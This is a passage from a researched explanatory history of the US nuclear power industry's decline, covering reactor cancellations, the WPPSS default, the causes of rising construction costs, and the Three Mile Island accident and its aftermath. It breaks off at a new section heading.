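In July 1975 the Federal Energy Administration questioned 72 utilities about delays to 230 coal and nuclear generating units. Its head, Frank Zarb, told a Senate subcommittee that the main causes were, in order, financing, uncertain demand and regulation (*Statement of Frank G. Zarb*, 1975). Few utilities blamed shortages of labour or equipment. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) listed slower demand growth first, followed by financing, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, and doubts about the future of nuclear power.

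The Energy Information Administration examined each of the 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982, using state commission decisions and interviews with the owners. Utilities could give more than one reason for a cancellation.

| Reason given | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower demand forecasts | 52 |
| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
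| A state refused its approval | 6 |

Utilities blamed financing alone for five cancellations and federal safety regulation alone for none. But these categories overlap, and the agency warned that the reason a utility gave was not necessarily the cause. A new safety rule that delays a plant by two years also adds interest and may make coal look cheaper, so the utility may attribute the cancellation to financing or cost. The list is good evidence that demand mattered a great deal, but much weaker evidence that regulation mattered little.

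Coal plants offer a better comparison, because their owners faced the same customers, lenders and state commissions but did not need a nuclear licence. By the agency's count, utilities cancelled 100 reactors, with a capacity of almost 110,000 megawatts, and 39 units that would have burned coal or other fossil fuels, with a capacity of about 23,000 megawatts. The general slump therefore explains why utilities cut back on building, but something else must explain why they cancelled so many more reactors than fossil-fuel units.

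Utilities turned away from reactors partly because reactors cost more and took longer to build than coal plants, which made them the obvious projects to cancel when money was short and the future uncertain. An average coal plant took 40 to 50% less time to build. Between plants finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, the real cost of a reactor rose about fivefold, compared with about threefold for a coal plant. Utilities still wanted some large power plants, but they no longer wanted to order nuclear ones. In 1982 they expected to open 43,000 megawatts of coal plants between 1988 and 1991, and only 11,000 megawatts of reactors, all of them ordered years before.

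### How much of the decline came before Three Mile Island

Energy researchers Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey reported in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (2013) that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many accounts blame for the decline. The yearly figures above give a similar result, with 53 of 124 cancellations, or 43%, by the end of 1978.

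The finding shows that the decline began before the accident, and the order figures show this even more clearly, since orders had already fallen from 42 a year to two. The accident did not necessarily cause the other 60% either, because many of those reactors belonged to utilities that were still lowering the forecasts they had made in the early 1970s. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of ...?*, an earlier article by the same two researchers, makes the fuller case. It argues that slow demand, high interest rates, an industry that had scaled up too quickly, lost public trust and new competition from independent power producers together mattered more than the accident. It also acknowledges that nobody will probably ever know the exact shares, and suggests comparing construction times with demand growth state by state to get a better estimate.

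Counting cancellations also gives a planned reactor the same weight as a partly built one. Before 1980 utilities had cancelled no reactor on which construction had begun, and many of the plants they cancelled early did not yet have a site. Between 1980 and 1982 they abandoned 18 reactors already under construction, one of them 27% complete. Public Service of Indiana had spent more than $400 million on the second Marble Hill reactor by the middle of 1982, and the NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists both Marble Hill units as cancelled in 1985. Measured in money, much more of the collapse came after the accident than the 40% figure suggests.

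The figure also does not settle the argument over regulation, although people sometimes use it that way. The AEC and the NRC had been adding requirements since the start of the decade, so regulation could have discouraged orders well before 1979. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, accepts that the industry was dead before Three Mile Island and blames rising costs, which had made reactors uneconomic by 1975. He points out that organised protest was only beginning then, that about two Americans in three still supported new reactors until 1978, and that voters in half a dozen states rejected proposals to halt construction in 1976. This is decent evidence against blaming protesters or public opinion. But the dates of cancellation cannot show how much of the rise in cost came from regulation.

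### The Washington Public Power Supply System

The worst financial failure of the period happened in the Pacific Northwest. Power there came mostly from dams on the Columbia River, and by the 1960s engineers expected to run out of good dam sites. In 1968 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' electricity, planned 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of small public utilities in Washington State, agreed to build five of the reactors. It had previously built one 27.5-megawatt hydroelectric project and a generating plant attached to a government reactor.

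Bonneville was not allowed to own power plants, so it paid for the first three reactors through an arrangement called net billing. In an example from the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's history of the project, a local utility owes Bonneville $20,000 a month for electricity and owes the Supply System $15,000 for its share of a reactor. The utility pays the Supply System $15,000 and sends Bonneville the remaining $5,000. Bonneville has in effect paid the utility's share, and it recovers the money by raising rates for all its customers. In 1972 a change in the tax rules ended this method for new plants. For reactors 4 and 5, the Supply System relied instead on contracts with 88 local utilities, which promised to pay their shares whether or not the plants ran.

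The utilities signed because they expected a shortage. In June 1976 Bonneville formally notified them that by the mid-1980s it could not meet the growth in their demand without new sources of power. The forecasts behind this warning were partly circular. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many of the small utilities, which sent them to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total to Bonneville. The forecasts turned out to be too high by 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year, roughly the output of half a reactor to one and a half reactors. The forecasters had also assumed that electricity was so cheap that customers would not cut back if the price rose.

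The price rose because of the reactors. The estimated cost of all five went from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). Bonneville's wholesale price quadrupled between 1979 and 1983, and customers used less power, which helped make the plants unnecessary. The region's planners had expected demand to grow by 7% a year in the 1970s, but it grew by 4%, and by 1983 forecasters expected 2%.

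The Supply System cancelled reactors 4 and 5 in January 1982, and a few months later it stopped work on reactor 1, which was about two-thirds complete. The 88 utilities now owed some $7 billion in principal and interest over thirty years for the two cancelled reactors. One small island cooperative put its share at $45 million, enough to raise its members' rates by 60%, according to OPALCO's *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle*. Many of the utilities went to court. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utility districts and cooperatives had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts, according to Financial History (2022). The districts and cooperatives stopped paying, and that summer the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in US history. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* reports that bondholders eventually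 recovered about ten cents on the dollar.

Unlike private utilities, the Supply System could sell tax-exempt bonds, and the bonds for its first three reactors had an AA rating because Bonneville backed them. Private companies that ran short of money in 1974 mostly gave up reactors they had not begun to build. The Supply System could still borrow, so it kept building even though demand was no longer growing as planned. Only reactor 2 ever ran, starting in 1984. Electricity customers in the Northwest are due to keep paying for unfinished reactors until 2044.

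## Why American reactors became more expensive to build

Reactors begun in 1974 or 1975 cost nearly four times as much per kilowatt in labour, materials and equipment as those begun in 1966 or 1967, adjusted to 1982 dollars and excluding interest. The figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, which covers 75 plants started between 1966 and 1977 and due to be running by the end of 1986.

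| Construction began | Plants | Owner's first estimate of overnight cost | Actual overnight cost | Months to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 112 |

The last row looks better than it should, because only the faster projects from those years could be running by 1986.

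With financing included, the real cost rose from about $700 to $3,100 per kilowatt. Overnight cost, which excludes financing, made up three-quarters of the increase. Interest added less to the real cost than to the bills because inflation was higher than the interest rate on construction loans in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Most of the rise therefore came from the amount of work and material that went into each plant. Owners did not foresee this, and they still underestimated the final cost when their plants were 90% complete.

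A Harvard and MIT team led by Irvin Bupp found that reactor costs rose two to three times as fast as coal plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). Something particular to reactors was driving up their cost. Regulation is the obvious explanation, but manufacturers had also scaled up reactors faster than coal plants, and most reactor owners had little experience with them.

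### Costs that rose with experience

Most products get cheaper as companies make more of them. Analysts describe this with a curve that relates the cost of a unit, C, to the total capacity built so far, x:

C = a × x^(−b)

learning rate = 100 × (1 − 2^(−b))

Here a is a constant and b measures how quickly cost falls. If b is 0.1, each doubling of capacity multiplies the cost by 0.93, which is a learning rate of 7%. Industry guidelines for new reactor designs assume about 6%.

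*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) calculated a learning rate of −115% for 107 American plants. Overnight cost rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling of cumulative capacity. At that rate, a plant that would have cost $1,000 per kilowatt cost $2,150 after one doubling and about $4,600 after two. To check whether particular designs had become cheaper despite the average, the paper also examined the four standard designs with more than 8,000 megawatts in service. Costs had risen for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

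American nuclear capacity doubled about every two years from 1966 to 1976, so a rate per doubling also captures whatever else changed in those two years, including the rules. The figure therefore does not mean that practice made builders worse. Comparisons that start with the turnkey plants also exaggerate the rise. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) points out that utilities reported only the low fixed prices they had paid for those plants.

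Eash-Gates and colleagues traced the rise in costs using a model that an engineering firm, United Engineers & Constructors, had kept for the Department of Energy. The model divides the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 accounts, and the design stayed the same throughout. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These are the costs of engineering, purchasing, scheduling, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll insurance, as opposed to the plant's physical parts and the labour that installs them.

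The same firm estimated that labour costs rose by 18.7% a year from 1976 to 1988 and material costs by 7.7%, while general inflation ran at 5.5%. At those rates, labour would have become almost eight times as expensive over the twelve years, and materials about two and a half times. More than half of the labour cost was for engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals.

These accounts show what utilities paid for, but not why they needed it. In the last update to its model, in 1988, the firm blamed the growing number of safety rules and standards, designs that kept changing in response, rework, too little time between engineering and construction, managers preoccupied with inspections and prudence reviews, and the poor morale all this caused.

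### Stricter requirements

Regulation raises costs most directly by requiring more equipment or stronger structures. The AEC and the NRC published regulatory guides, which describe designs and methods the regulator will accept. Companies could propose alternatives, but in practice the guides often worked as rules. Their number grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a 1981 book by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an analysis by Brian Potter for a think tank that favours building more, quotes the book at length.

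Builders had to strengthen structures and restrain pipes against earthquakes, shield equipment from fragments of broken machinery, and separate backup systems so that one fire or flood could not disable them all. They also had to add instruments and test parts under harsher conditions. The Atomic Industrial Forum, then the industry's trade association, estimated that the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per kilowatt and tripled the design work. A 1980 Oak Ridge estimate put the growth in materials at only 25 to 50%.

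Many of the new rules corrected real omissions. Engineers had not designed plants for earthquakes until a utility proposed building a plant at Bodega Bay, California, near the San Andreas fault. Further study showed that severe earthquakes were possible in many more places than engineers had thought. Tornado rules similarly began with an application to build in a tornado-prone part of the country.

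Komanoff thought that the growth of nuclear power itself raised the cost of each reactor, because rules would inevitably tighten as the number of reactors increased. If that number rises tenfold, each reactor has to be ten times safer just to keep accidents as rare as before. More reactors also reveal more faults, and the regulator responded to each fault with a rule that it applied to other plants too.

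### Rules that changed during construction

A new requirement costs much more once a plant is half built. If designers know a pipe must pass through a beam, they can leave a hole for it. If the beam is already in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers may have to reroute the pipe and everything next to it while other crews wait. The regulator often applied its latest standards to plants already under construction. Some of these plants had been designed with little room for extra pipes and cables, to save steel and concrete.

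Christopher Bassett, of Ohio's utility commission, broke down the cost of the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, which opened in 1977. His figures appear in the National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980), written for state commissioners.

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Original budget, 1967 | 136 |
| Inflation in wages and materials | 86 |
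| Larger reactor, cooling tower and land | 30 |
| Changes the regulator required: | |
| – the modifications themselves | 195 |
| – lost productivity from fitting them late | 72 |
| – extra interest | 110 |
| – training and acceptance | 21 |
| **Final cost** | **650** |

Bassett attributed $398 million, or 61% of the final cost and 77% of the overrun, to changes required by the regulator. Only about half of that sum paid for the modifications themselves. The estimate depends on Bassett's judgement, and the extra interest reflects the high inflation of the time as well as delay. Still, it is one of the few breakdowns by someone who worked for neither the industry nor its opponents.

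Changing rules also made it harder to agree on a fixed price, because both sides first had to know what the finished plant would contain. The National Regulatory Research Institute thought a fixed-price or incentive contract needed at least 80% of the engineering to be finished first. Owners mostly used cost-plus contracts instead, which pay the builder's costs plus a profit. These contracts gave the builder little reason to save money, and many utilities did not monitor the work closely enough to notice waste.

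Regulators caused only some of the changes. On one project they directly prompted about 40%, while the utility asked for another 35%, in some cases perhaps because it expected the regulator to want them. In a 1974 survey of 47 plants, the Atomic Industrial Forum attributed nearly half the delays to changes in regulation, and about a fifth to late equipment and low labour productivity. The forum had an interest in blaming regulation, but it was also well placed to ask builders what had delayed them.

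### Documentation and inspection

Even when a nuclear plant used the same steel and cable as a coal plant, builders had to prove that each piece was the right one and that they had installed it correctly. At Diablo Canyon in California, the owner could name the crew that had installed the wire in every safety-related circuit and the reel it had come from. When workers there found two parts in each other's way, they had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer, and wait for an approved drawing before moving either one. The process took days or weeks and happened thousands of times.

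Potter cites a 2017 estimate that quality control accounts for 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of structural steel. Some nuclear-grade components cost fifty times as much as ordinary industrial ones. Many manufacturers consider the paperwork too much trouble for a small market, and the resulting lack of competition explains part of the higher price.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that NRC inspectors and other safety staff slowed work on site enough to cause about 30% of the increase in the containment building's construction cost between 1976 and 2017. They made no such estimate for the rest of the plant, but Potter mistakenly applies the figure to whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and most of the rise in the building's cost came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted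 a new design with a much thicker steel shell.

The 30% also does not measure the full effect of regulation, even on the containment. The study used engineering judgement to divide the increase among several causes. It attributed about another 30% to research and design changes, some of which had safety aims, and roughly 40% to problems such as poor morale and missing tools, which may have been indirect results of regulation. The first 30% is best read as the part of the increase that could be connected most directly to safety checks.

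In a 1980 survey, construction workers at nuclear sites said they lost an average of about 30 hours per working week.

| Reason | Hours lost per week |
|---|---|
| Waiting for materials | 6.8 |
| Redoing work | 5.8 |
| Overcrowded work areas | 4.6 |
| Waiting for tools | 4.3 |
| Coordinating with other crews | 3.5 |
| Waiting for inspections | 2.6 |
| Waiting for instructions | 2.3 |

Inspections account for less than a tenth of the lost time, while a lack of materials and tools accounts for more than a third. Some of the time lost to missing materials may also be due to regulation, because a late design change can leave a crew without the right ones, but a shortage of tools is hard to blame on the NRC.

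Productivity kept falling, and by 1987 workers installed about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour than in 1976. Productivity fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry as a whole, and the sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Management, scale and unfinished designs

Some companies built reactors much more cheaply than others at about the same time. The National Regulatory Research Institute lists costs by the year plants opened, in dollars per kilowatt, not adjusted for inflation.

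| Year opened | Plants | Cheapest | Average | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 5 | $118 | $164 | $219 |
| 1973 | 9 | $138 | $217 | $298 |
| 1975 | 9 | $288 | $457 | $541 |
| 1977 | 9 | $288 | $555 | $865 |

In 1977 the most expensive plant cost three times as much as the cheapest. Differences in size, site and starting date explain part of that gap, and plants that took longer to build also faced more new rules. But the companies building them all dealt with the same federal regulator.

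The Energy Information Administration ran a regression that held several of these differences constant. It found that utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. Their costs also fell as they gained experience. When outside firms managed the work, the firms' experience had no measurable effect on what the owner paid.

The comparison probably makes self-management look better than it was, since the utilities most likely to try it were large ones that planned several reactors. The National Regulatory Research Institute thought that a major utility might need ten times its usual construction staff. Komanoff found that plants cost more than average where the utility did both the design and the construction, though there were only six of them. He spoke at antinuclear rallies in 1979 but now supports nuclear power, and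 he has since put more weight on management. In a new paper described on his website (2026), Komanoff and James Boucher accuse Georgia Power of bungling both pairs of reactors at its Vogtle plant.

An audit of the Salem plant in New Jersey suggested that management played a smaller role. The auditors thought better methods could have saved $22 million to $70 million, at most about 8% of a $900 million overrun. They compared Salem with acceptable practice rather than with the best builders, and did not judge whether anyone could have done better in such unsettled conditions. Pennsylvania's commission still disallowed part of the cost, while New Jersey's accepted the owners' explanation.

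Utilities also started building before their designs were finished, which the two-step licence allowed but did not require. Any detail that engineers had left open could then force changes elsewhere, even if no regulation changed.

Bigger reactors did not save the money that manufacturers had promised. The Energy Information Administration estimated that a reactor 25% larger would have cost 12% less per kilowatt if it had taken no longer to build. But a reactor that size took 18% longer, and reactors that took that much longer cost 22% more. Together these effects made the larger reactor about 7% more expensive per kilowatt.

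Before 1970, during the first rush of orders, bottlenecks probably raised costs more than regulation did. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the early increases to bottlenecks among builders, equipment suppliers and the AEC's licensing staff. They consider changes in licensing the main cause only from 1970 on, and they trace many of those changes to the groups that contested licences.

### A model of who caused the overruns

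*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) tries to divide the blame. It starts by comparing two more versions of United Engineers' cost model, one for a well-run 1,144-megawatt plant opening in 1987 and the other for a typical one. The well-run plant had an overnight cost of $1.456 billion and took 72 months to build, compared with $2.529 billion and 98 months for the typical plant. With interest at 4%, the typical plant cost $1.31 billion more in 1987 dollars.

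| Who caused it | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

These shares depend heavily on assumptions. The authors first assume that workers at the typical plant were 75% as productive as those at the well-run one, a figure that they take from recent experience at Vogtle. They then calculate how much rework would explain the rest of the cost gap, and find that it must have multiplied direct costs by 1.327. This factor has three parts:

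1.327 = 1.127 (designers' mistakes) × 1.063 (builders' mistakes) × 1.107 (unfinished design)

The first two parts follow from ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, with the designers at 1.0 and the builders at 1.5. The third part is the remainder. The paper assigns all of it to the regulator because the NRC often ordered design changes in that period, but acknowledges that the designers would have caused some of it.

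Changing the ratings changes the answer a great deal. The first and last rows below apply the paper's formulas to other ratings.

| Rating of designers | Rating of builders | Regulator's share | Design and management's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | About 10% | About 40% |
| 1.0 | 1.5 (as published) | 22.2% | 40.6% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | Nearly 60% | About 16% |

Forsyth and colleagues call their work a stylised exercise, meant mainly to show how contracts can punish firms for other firms' mistakes, so the 22.2% should not be quoted as a measurement of regulation's effect. The figure also leaves out much of what people usually mean by the cost of regulation. Both plants opened in 1987 and had to meet the standards of that time, so the $1.456 billion already includes any equipment that the rules required in both. The model divides up the gap between a good project and an ordinary one, but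 it does not explain why even the good one cost so much more than a plant from the 1960s.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

William Mooz of the RAND Corporation and Komanoff examined that rise over time in older regressions, which adjusted for inflation in construction costs and for features such as size, cooling towers and the designers' experience. Mooz found in 1978 that each year of delay in getting a construction permit added about $140 per kilowatt. Komanoff found that costs rose by 13.5% a year for plants opening from 1971 to 1978, and by about 50% each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. His equation accounted for 92% of the variation in cost between plants.

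Mooz and Komanoff both attributed this underlying rise to regulation, but neither measured regulation directly. Mooz used the date of the permit as a proxy, and Komanoff used the amount of nuclear capacity. Both proxies would also reflect anything else that got steadily worse during the 1970s, such as a shortage of skilled workers.

Counting the rules does not separate the effect of regulation from that of other changes over the same years. The number of regulatory guides grew by about 17 a year from 1971 to 1978. If each guide added 1% to the cost of a plant, costs would rise by about 18% a year. An equation that ignored the guides and raised costs by 18% a year would fit the same plants almost equally well. The data can show which equation is right only if the number of guides grew unevenly, rising slowly in some periods or jumping within a single year. Reactors were also getting larger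 over those years, and the industry was gaining experience.

The Energy Information Administration used the date construction began to predict costs, because neither the number of regulations nor total nuclear capacity predicted them better. Other things being equal, overnight cost rose by about 9% for each year later that construction started. The agency took this to be the effect of stricter rules minus any savings from experience. Over eight years, that increase doubles the cost. Separately, each 1% increase in construction time was associated with a 1.2% increase in overnight cost, so the lengthening from 91 to 132 months would raise the cost by more than half. Together, the two effects would make the cost about three times as high, which accounts for most of the nearly fourfold rise in the agency's figures.

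But schedules themselves grew longer because rules changed, managers lost control of the work, or idle crews became demoralized. The agency could not separate these causes with the data it had, and it recommended studying each plant's history to find the reasons for particular changes. Montgomery and Quirk had already decided against a statistical model because there were few plants and each site was different.

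Komanoff's work drew criticism at the time. In *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs*, the nuclear engineer Doan Phung questioned whether the model accounted for enough of the political influences on cost. In The Christian Science Monitor's *King Coal*, a spokesman for the Atomic Industrial Forum said that reactor costs would level off, but conceded that Komanoff had described the industry's problems well.

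### The case for regulation as the main cause

The best argument for blaming regulation is that it contributed to many of the other causes. When the NRC required stronger pipe supports in a half-built plant, engineers redrew the plans, crews waited for new parts, and supervisors rearranged the schedule. The owner recorded the costs as engineering, labour and management. A study that treats management as a separate cause may therefore understate regulation's effect. Ted Nordhaus, who wants nuclear regulation reformed, argues that progressive supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation had much effect on cost because admitting it would sound too much like a call for deregulation.

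The pattern of costs supports this argument in part. Reactor costs rose faster than coal plant costs, and productivity fell faster at nuclear sites than elsewhere in construction. The cheapest reactor to open in 1977 cost 144% more per kilowatt than the cheapest to open in 1971, while general prices rose by a little under 50%. Bad management is a poor explanation for a rise that affected even the best builders, though it could explain why some plants cost more than others in the same year.

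Critics of this view can reply that the rules resulted partly from the industry's own decisions. It scaled up its reactors before anyone had experience with large ones, and began building them before the designs were finished. When tests or accidents exposed a weakness, the regulator had to choose between ordering changes in dozens of unfinished plants and letting them open with a known fault. A slower expansion would have exposed many of the same problems while there were fewer plants to alter. The well-run plant in the United Engineers model also shows that a company could meet the 1987 standards for little more than half the typical cost.

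Regulation was probably the largest cause of the rise in construction costs during the 1970s, if its effects include the disruption from changing rules as well as the equipment those rules required. The best evidence is the Davis-Besse figures and the rising cost of even the cheapest plants. No study supports a precise estimate of regulation's share, and the large differences between builders suggest that good management could have offset much of the increase.

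It is also unclear how much of the regulatory cost was waste. The National Regulatory Research Institute estimated that equally strict but more stable rules would have saved up to 10% of a plant's cost. Similarly, Davis-Besse lost 11% in productivity by fitting changes late. Komanoff thought that if designers had known the standards of the late 1970s from the start, annual cost growth might have been 3 or 4 percentage points lower than the actual 13.5%. By these estimates, most of the added cost came from the safety requirements themselves, and we cannot tell from construction records whether those were worth the money.

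## The Three Mile Island accident and the rules that followed

On March 28, 1979, about half the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, melted within a few hours. The reactor was one of the newest in service. Very little dangerous radiation escaped, but it was the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. The NRC stopped issuing licences while it decided what to change. Utilities still had dozens of reactors under construction, and many of the NRC's new rules applied to these as well as to running plants.

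### The morning of March 28

Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, had put the reactor into commercial service three months earlier. The reactor, a pressurised-water design made by Babcock & Wilcox, was running at 97% of full power. Workers had spent several hours trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies water on its way back to the steam generators. At 4 a.m. the pumps in that equipment stopped, and the main pumps feeding the steam generators stopped a second later. The turbine shut down automatically. Backup pumps started, but two valves on their pipes were closed, and the operators did not notice for eight minutes.

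The steam generators were no longer removing heat, so the water around the core grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened after three seconds to reduce the pressure, and after eight seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it.

A light on the control panel had gone out, so the operators thought the valve was closed. The light showed only whether current was flowing to the valve to open it. A gauge on the tank that caught the escaping water would have revealed the leak, but it was behind the seven-foot-high instrument panels. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F (141°C), but it usually ran hot because of a small leak, and the crew ignored the reading. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, one of the operators,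 later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

After two minutes the emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Two and a half minutes later the crew turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

They did this because the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure with a cushion of steam above the water, was filling quickly. They had been trained not to let it fill up, since they could lose control of the pressure without the steam. They also relied on its level to judge how much water was in the reactor, which had no gauge for the water covering the core. But the tank was filling while the core lost water, because the open valve was on top of the tank and water rose through the tank to escape. Steam forming around the fuel then pushed more water into the tank.

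Soon after 5 a.m., the four large pumps that drive water through the core began to shake because they were pumping a mix of water and steam. The crew shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 to protect them. Until then, the flow of water and steam had kept the core cool enough. After the pumps stopped, steam collected at the top of the vessel, the water fell below the top of the fuel, and the fuel's hot metal cladding reacted with the steam to produce hydrogen.

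Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift, suspected the relief valve and had a backup valve closed at 6:22. By then about 32,000 gallons had escaped, more than a third of the cooling water. The loss averaged about 225 gallons a minute, less than a quarter of what the emergency pumps could supply. Nobody added enough water for almost another hour, and parts of the core reached 4,000°F (2,200°C) or more. Walker concludes that the operators could have prevented serious damage in the first hundred minutes by closing the valve, leaving the emergency pumps alone or keeping the large pumps running.

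The crew got one of the large pumps running again that evening, but the crisis lasted for days because nobody knew what state the core was in. On March 30, Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 144,000 people left, many from much farther away. Experts didn't discover that much of the core had melted until the cleanup years later. Walker believes Thornburgh would have ordered a full evacuation if officials had known about the melting at the time.

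### The release and its effects on health

The molten fuel did not get through the steel vessel. The first fuel to reach the bottom cooled in the water there and formed a crust, which shielded the steel from the rest. An international study that ended in 1993 found that the vessel was stronger than experts had believed, but could not establish how close it had come to failing.

The accident released up to 13 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of noble gases, which disperse quickly and do not build up in the body. The core also held 64 million curies of iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer, but fewer than 20 curies escaped. Most of the iodine had dissolved in water or stuck to metal surfaces inside the containment.

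According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem from the accident. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 millirem a year. A person who stood at the edge of the site throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem.

Regulators usually assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. A common estimate is five extra cancer deaths for every 10,000 people who each receive 1,000 millirem. On that assumption, the expected number of deaths is

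2,000,000 × (1/1,000) × (5/10,000) = 1

About 400,000 of those 2 million people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect one more death. But a study could detect a much larger effect, and finding one would suggest that the dose estimates were wrong.

Researchers disagreed about whether radiation from the accident had caused cancer. Maureen Hatch and colleagues at Columbia University examined hospital records from 1975 to 1985 for people living within ten miles of the plant, and reported in 1990 that they had found no convincing evidence that it had. Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the same data in 1997. They concluded that leukaemia and lung cancer had increased with exposure, and that the plant had probably released more radiation than officials thought.

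Evelyn Talbott's group at the University of Pittsburgh then followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, using 1979 interviews about where each person had been during the accident. By 1998, the number of cancer deaths among them was almost the same as the group expected. The group did find a slight increase among people with the highest estimated doses, but this could have been due to chance. Talbott's study is better evidence than the hospital records because it followed individuals for nearly twenty years, long enough for slow cancers to appear. It makes a large effect unlikely but cannot rule out a small one. In December 2003, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of about 2,000 people who said the accident had harmed them, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The court said they had not shown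 that they received a large enough dose.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, also built by Babcock & Wilcox. On September 24, 1977, the plant lost its feedwater, the same kind of relief valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off the emergency pumps. After about twenty-two minutes, one of them realised what was wrong and closed the backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so it produced roughly a tenth as much decay heat as the one at Three Mile Island.

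Safety engineers at Babcock & Wilcox recognised the danger and drafted a memorandum telling owners of similar plants not to turn off emergency cooling. They warned that the same action in other conditions could well have caused a serious accident. The memorandum got lost among the company's divisions and never reached the owners. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, separately worked out that a high water level in the pressuriser could mislead operators during a small leak. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had drafts of his analysis but did not act on them.

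NRC inspectors also investigated Davis-Besse but decided it raised no problem for other plants. James Creswell, a regional inspector, disagreed and kept pressing the matter. In early March 1979 he took it to two of the five commissioners. On March 29, the day after the Three Mile Island accident, one of them, John Ahearne, asked the staff for a report.

### What the Kemeny commission blamed

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979, the commission reported that preventing another such accident would require fundamental changes in the industry and, above all, in the NRC's attitudes. It thought the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

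The commission did not put most of the blame on the four men on shift. All had trained in the nuclear navy, and operators at Three Mile Island scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations. Time's *Energy* quoted the commission's complaint that these examinations did not stress a fundamental understanding of the reactor, and that the instructors had no more formal education than their students. The pass mark was 70%, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, and applicants who barely passed did not have to take further training. Courses covered routine tasks and minor faults but gave operators little practice in diagnosing unfamiliar problems. The control room's undifferentiated alarms and badly placed gauges made such problems harder to diagnose.

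The NRC and the industry had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, the subject of the long hearings of 1972–73. Such a break develops so fast that machines have to control it, while a small leak develops slowly and its outcome depends on people. Regulators had assumed that if a plant could survive a large break, they need not worry much about smaller ones. In 1975, however, WASH-1400 had pointed to small leaks and human error as the greater danger.

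The Presidential Commission also warned that regulations as voluminous and complex as the NRC's could make plants less safe, because companies put so much effort into compliance that they came to equate it with safety. Advocates of deregulation can fairly cite that passage, but the commission wanted a more demanding regulator, and a proposal to suspend new construction permits fell just short of a majority among its members.

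Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer whom the NRC hired to lead its own inquiry, reached much the same conclusions. His report described the agency as "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter rejected this on his advisers' advice and proposed giving the chairman more power instead.

### The licensing pause and the action plan

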